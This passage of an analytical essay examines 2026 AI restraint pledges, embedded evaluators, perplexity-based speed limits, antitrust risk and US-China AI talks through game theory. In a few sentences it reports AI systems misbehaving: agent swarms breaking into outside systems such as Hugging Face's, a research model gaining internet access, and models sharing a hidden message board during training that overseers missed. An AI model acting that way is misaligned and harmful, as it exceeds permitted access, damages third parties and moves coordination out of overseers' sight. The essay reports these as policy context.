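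The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the dialogue promised by the United States, China and Russia useful but badly insufficient. It notes that the three countries, along with Britain and France, have held formal nuclear discussions since 2010 without tangible results. It proposes that all five freeze the size of their nuclear forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. After his summit with Trump and Xi, Putin acknowledged that its declaration set no ambitious goals and said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

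## Pledges of restraint by AI developers and governments

Companies and governments have made many promises about AI since 2023, but nobody can force them to keep most of these promises, the same weakness Putin admitted in the Shenzhen declaration. The strength of a promise depends on whether it is conditional on what rivals do, whether outsiders can tell if it is being kept, and what whoever made it would lose by breaking it.

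### Promises with an exit

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish policies for handling severe risks. Each would decide in advance what level of risk was intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Taken literally, this was a promise of unconditional restraint, but each company set its own limits and judged for itself whether it had reached them. Several missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing a policy and faced no penalty.

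METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' policies commonly include conditions for halting development until safeguards are ready. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made their promises depend partly on what competitors do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, and it must announce the adjustment.

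In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its original commitment to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. The third version of its policy promised instead to delay development if Anthropic believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that nobody would benefit if Anthropic stopped while competitors raced ahead.

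Critics thought the company had abandoned its best-known promise as soon as it became expensive to keep. Kaplan's defence is sound if the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. But these clauses contain only the threat to race if others do, which is the easier part of a conditional commitment. Neither policy includes the harder part, a promise to hold back if others do, in terms that a competitor could check. If several companies each reserve the right to adjust their rules to match the least careful one, a single reckless release could also lead all of them to weaken their rules.

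### Amodei's plan

Some of the pressure for stronger measures came from inside the companies. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, which fairly describes the dilemma they face.

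*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, proposed that AI companies continue training models but take enough time to make each one safe, with outsiders confirming that they had. Amodei gave two reasons for the change of pace. First, AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI. Second, during a cybersecurity test that summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

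The plan has three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of its own employees. They check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

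Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. A company can take this step alone because it does not slow the company down. The second step requires real restraint, and Anthropic did not commit to it unless others joined.

Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Hassabis responded favourably in public the same day. Seventeen days later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's new official term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring,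 an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives all the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies "accepting responsibility". The accord is unconditional, and it has the merit of naming outside audits, since people can see whether a company carries them out. But it does not address speed, so a company could comply fully and still race.

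### Evaluators inside the companies

METR was the first to test what such access reveals when, in the autumn of 2026, it used a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and other internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

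This did not break Amodei's pledge, because he had promised access, not a unilateral slowdown. But it suggests that his company behaved as the Prisoner's Dilemma predicts while he argued for a way out of it.

The assessment also found a difference between Anthropic's public and internal accounts. In August the company had told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that internally the company's central estimate was just below two, with a note that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The two accounts are consistent, but the public one was more reassuring.

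Competitors and the public had to take most of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, and that it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material could speed up other developers, so the transparency-security trade-off arises between companies too. METR kept the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its conclusions depended on them. A competitor that trusts METR therefore learns something, as a state would from a neutral inspector.

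OpenAI has partly followed. Altman pledged on 12 September to give evaluators the same employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert the people and systems controlling them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

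Many safety researchers told NPR that the pilot fell far short of Altman's September pledge (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that it does not meet the pledge, but he welcomes it because the organisations are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to admit them (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. Apollo obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so outsiders can at least learn how narrow the access was.

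Neither Apollo's task nor Transluce's includes checking how fast OpenAI is advancing. Evaluators who study whether a model deceives people might never notice that a company had exceeded a limit on how fast it may advance. As of December 2026, Anthropic is the only developer to have adopted the first step of Amodei's plan in full, and nobody has agreed to the second.

### A common speed limit

The second step needs a quantity to limit, and in November 2026 Pachocki proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model that gives the actual next word a probability of one half, on a geometric average, has a perplexity of 2. At one quarter the perplexity is 4, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, called the loss. Pachocki suggested that developers commit not to cross limits based on perplexity and other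 measurements until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a definite milestone.

He also published OpenAI's own figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes his admission that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". On 4 December Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's curve and said he was responding in kind. The exchange resembles the small, reciprocated concessions that Osgood recommended, though the companies gave up secrecy without slowing down.

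*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates from OpenAI's figures that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. A limit set 0.05 below the current level would have taken more than two years to reach at the old rate but would take less than four months at the new one, leaving little time to negotiate the next limit.

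Loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for doing tasks well. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan worries that a limit on loss would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own safety problems, and that they could use the waiting time to invent better training methods.

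Better methods also make limits on computing power less effective. Kaplan writes that such methods account for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report training runs above that number, so it would not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available.

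Three members of the AI Futures Project found further problems with the limit. A company could train an excellent model that gave zero probability to any text containing the letter Z. The model's perplexity would then be infinite, so it would satisfy any limit. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones, and they might not always agree on what counts as a trick. Discoveries that companies couldn't use under the limit would also accumulate, so a company that broke it, or a spy who stole the discoveries, could advance very quickly. Such a rapid advance would shrink the response window in Gan's model.

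In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) still support Pachocki's proposed limit. They would also restrict research into better training methods and appoint a neutral party to judge compliance, which Pachocki's proposal does not specify. They expect companies and auditors to fix a flawed standard once it exists. That seems right as long as the first version does not persuade governments that the problem is solved. Pachocki's limits would be observable if an independent party measured models' loss on shared data. No company has accepted such a limit, so the limits are not yet conditional and breaking them has no consequences.

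### What outsiders saw of OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work in 2026, which provides a small test of whether anyone could detect such a pause. Altman said the break-in at Hugging Face had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. After a research model later gained limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

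Everything the public knows about the length and extent of these pauses comes from OpenAI. On 29 September, in the middle of the last pause, the company held its annual developers' event and launched a personal assistant and many other products. A competitor judging OpenAI's pace by its releases would have concluded that the company was speeding up.

The pauses were also too short for most kinds of inspection. At the start of Gan's pause, monitoring can deter cheating even if it takes as long as 31 months, on average, to discover it. At that rate, inspectors would have had about a 1% chance of noticing within eleven days that the company was still training.

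According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI's models had shared what amounted to a message board during training for months, and even OpenAI found out only after the attack on Hugging Face. Employees and journalists sometimes knew things that no instrument would have shown. The New York Times reported on the day of the developers' event that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

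The pauses may not be evidence that OpenAI is willing to restrain itself. A company whose models are breaking into other people's computers has its own reasons to stop, including lawsuits and embarrassment, so even a developer determined to race might have done the same. But the pauses do weaken the claim that a leading company cannot stop even briefly without falling behind. OpenAI halted its most important work twice in two months, with no promise from anyone else, and was still among the leaders afterwards. It has since built a central system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This makes it easier to stop, and so to keep a promise to stop, but it does not let a rival verify that OpenAI has done so.

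### When a credible pact looks like a cartel

Outside inspection, common limits and penalties for cheating would make restraint more credible, but a price-fixing cartel needs the same things. American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn an agreement among competitors to limit output without considering whether it had benefits. A company may slow down on its own for any reason. Promising to slow down if its competitors do too is what solves the dilemma, but it also creates the legal risk.

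Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini made this argument in a federal lawsuit in California on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claims that the companies agreed to slow development when the other leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals, and that slower progress makes a paid subscription worth less. They cite the July staff statement as an earlier stage of the same plan. They object to private firms that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down alone or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

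A few friendly replies on social media are weak evidence of an agreement, and METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace makes it harder to argue that anyone had slowed. Companies' public statements can still be used against them, which is why the Justice Department took action against the airlines over their shared fare system.

Good intentions may not offer much protection under antitrust law either. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the US Supreme Court that its ban on price competition among members prevented dangerous buildings. The Court replied that the law does not allow a defence that competition itself is harmful. Companies have also been accused of using safety as a cover. In 1969 the Justice Department alleged that the largest American carmakers had used a joint research agreement on pollution controls to delay installing them. The carmakers settled without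 admitting it.

Legal costs can have a large effect on the game. In the original table (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), if a pact exposes each member to expected legal costs of 1, mutual restraint is worth only 2, and the gain from racing while the others hold back rises from 2 to 3. If the expected costs exceed 2, members would prefer that everyone race, and the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes Deadlock. Plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, so the expected costs can be substantial for companies with hundreds of millions of customers, even if they are unlikely to lose in court.

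Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman said OpenAI would welcome federal rules but did not need an exemption or new law to begin. Both may be right, because sharing safety research carries much less legal risk than agreeing on a maximum speed.

A waiver faces opposition from several sides. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who wants stricter control of AI companies, said "there is no world" in which he would exempt the most powerful companies in history from antitrust law. Trump has dismissed calls to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy". In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about a formal exemption. Most opposed it but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss.

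The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises. The government used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to let competitors coordinate medical supplies. A similar agreement among AI developers would address part of the plaintiffs' complaint, because officials would supervise the coordination. But the pact would then depend on an administration that wants American companies to move faster. The White House accord does not provide this defence, so subscribers can still sue despite the president's signature.

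### Developers outside the pact

Even a lawful pact would leave out some developers. The accord's six signatories do not include Amazon, Microsoft or any Chinese developer. In *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), Schelling addressed this problem by asking how large a group must be for its members to gain by cooperating even if no one else does.

Suppose there are ten developers. Each one that restrains itself loses 3 but reduces a shared danger, and that reduction benefits every developer, itself included, by 1. If nobody restrains itself, each developer gets 0. If *k* developers do, each of them gets *k* − 3 and each of the others gets *k*. A developer that held back alone would lose 2, and a group of three would break even. Four is the smallest group whose members would gain, by 1 each. If all ten held back, each would gain 7.

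A group that benefits its members may still be unstable. A member that leaves the group of four would get 3 instead of 1 if the other three carried on. But those three would then gain nothing, so they could credibly threaten to abandon the pact, which would leave the deserter with 0. In a group of ten, this threat would not be credible because the remaining nine would each still get 6 and would want to continue. A deserter could therefore expect 9 instead of 7. A larger pact does more good but is harder to hold together by threatening to end it.

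Competition from outsiders raises the minimum size of a worthwhile group. If each developer that keeps racing also takes business worth 0.5 from every member, four members would each lose 2, and the smallest worthwhile group would be six. The minimum also depends on how the danger arises. If a single reckless developer is enough to cause the catastrophe, restraint by the other nine achieves nothing, and the smallest group is all ten. Supporters of a pact among companies in democracies have to assume that the danger falls as each developer slows down. This is plausible for accidents during training, since each company that takes care reduces the number likely to cause one. It is less plausible for the danger from a technique that anybody can copy once it exists.

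*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a model in which such commitments help. Two developers race to a prize. In each round, each developer can take precautions, or skip them and move *s* times as fast. A developer that skips them may suffer a disaster, which destroys everything it has won. The payoffs per round below assume *s* = 1.5 and a prize worth 100 for each round of a careful race, and leave out small costs and earnings along the way.

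| Chance of disaster | Reckless alone (T) | Both careful (R) | Both reckless (P) | Careful alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 50 | 60 | 0 | Deadlock |
| 50% | 75 | 50 | 37.5 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 70% | 45 | 50 | 22.5 | 0 | Trust dilemma |
| 85% | 22.5 | 50 | 11.25 | 0 | Trust dilemma |

Both developers do better with precautions when the chance of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, here 33%. But recklessness still spreads until the chance reaches 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%, because up to that point it is the better choice for a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be reckless or take precautions. There is a case for intervention between those two values. Below 33%, a rule that punished all risk-taking would do harm, since both developers gain by going fast. A regulator would need to know the risk in advance to choose the right rule, and usually cannot.

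Han and colleagues therefore let each developer choose whether to sign a binding agreement. A developer that signs takes precautions only if the other has signed too. Developers that refuse to sign can go as fast as they like without punishment, but if one signs and then cheats, the other developer or an institution cuts its speed. In the example, a cheater loses its lead if the punishment cuts its speed by more than 0.5, and the cut must be larger if punishing also slows the punisher. Han and colleagues find that such agreements improve the outcome at all levels of risk in their short race.

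That result depends on the punishment, which none of the pledges of 2026 includes. Without it, the most successful liars in the model are developers that sign, benefit from their rivals' caution and race anyway. Two other assumptions make voluntary pacts look better than they should. First, a disaster in the model ruins only the reckless developer, which leaves out the shared catastrophe that worries Amodei. Second, developers in the model meet in pairs, so a company can be careful with a partner that has signed and reckless with one that has not. A real company has one research programme and cannot adjust its caution for each rival. In versions with more developers, the range in which caution wins without any help disappears.

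### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Governments would have to bring in the largest group outside the pledges. Before 2026, the United States and China had agreed on one narrow point, that humans and not AI should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed this in November 2024, and both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting.

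The 2026 talks covered more topics than earlier ones but produced less in writing. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke compares their accounts in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), and Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) also reports a claim by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

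| Term | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| A bilateral dialogue on AI and an incident channel (September) | A US announcement |
| "Joint guardrails" are necessary (November) | Trump's remarks, without details |
| AI should stay "always under human control" (November) | China's account of the talks |
| Humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI (November) | Bessent's remarks; in no written statement released after the talks |

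None of these is a promise to slow down. The November phrases from Trump and China are compatible but not identical, and each government could later truthfully say that it never accepted the other's version. Bessent's term would matter most if both sides had accepted it, but it is also the hardest to check. An inspector examining a drone or a command centre could not tell whether a person would approve its next strike, and a software update could later remove the need for that approval.

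The incident channel is useful because an AI system that escapes from a Chinese or American laboratory could look like an attack, and a government that can quickly explain the accident gives its rival a reason not to retaliate. The channel also requires neither side to reveal much, or to trust the other beyond a single conversation. Its value depends on whether a government would report an embarrassing failure to its main rival. OpenAI's months-long blind spot suggests that the government may also not learn of the failure in time.

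Supporters of the talks can point out that the first arms-control agreements also grew out of vague exchanges. If the two countries are in a trust dilemma, even a loose statement that both see the danger could raise each side's confidence in the other. But the same American administration has told its companies to press ahead and made beating China a central aim. Chinese officials can read those statements, which are easier to verify than anything the two presidents said to each other about AI.
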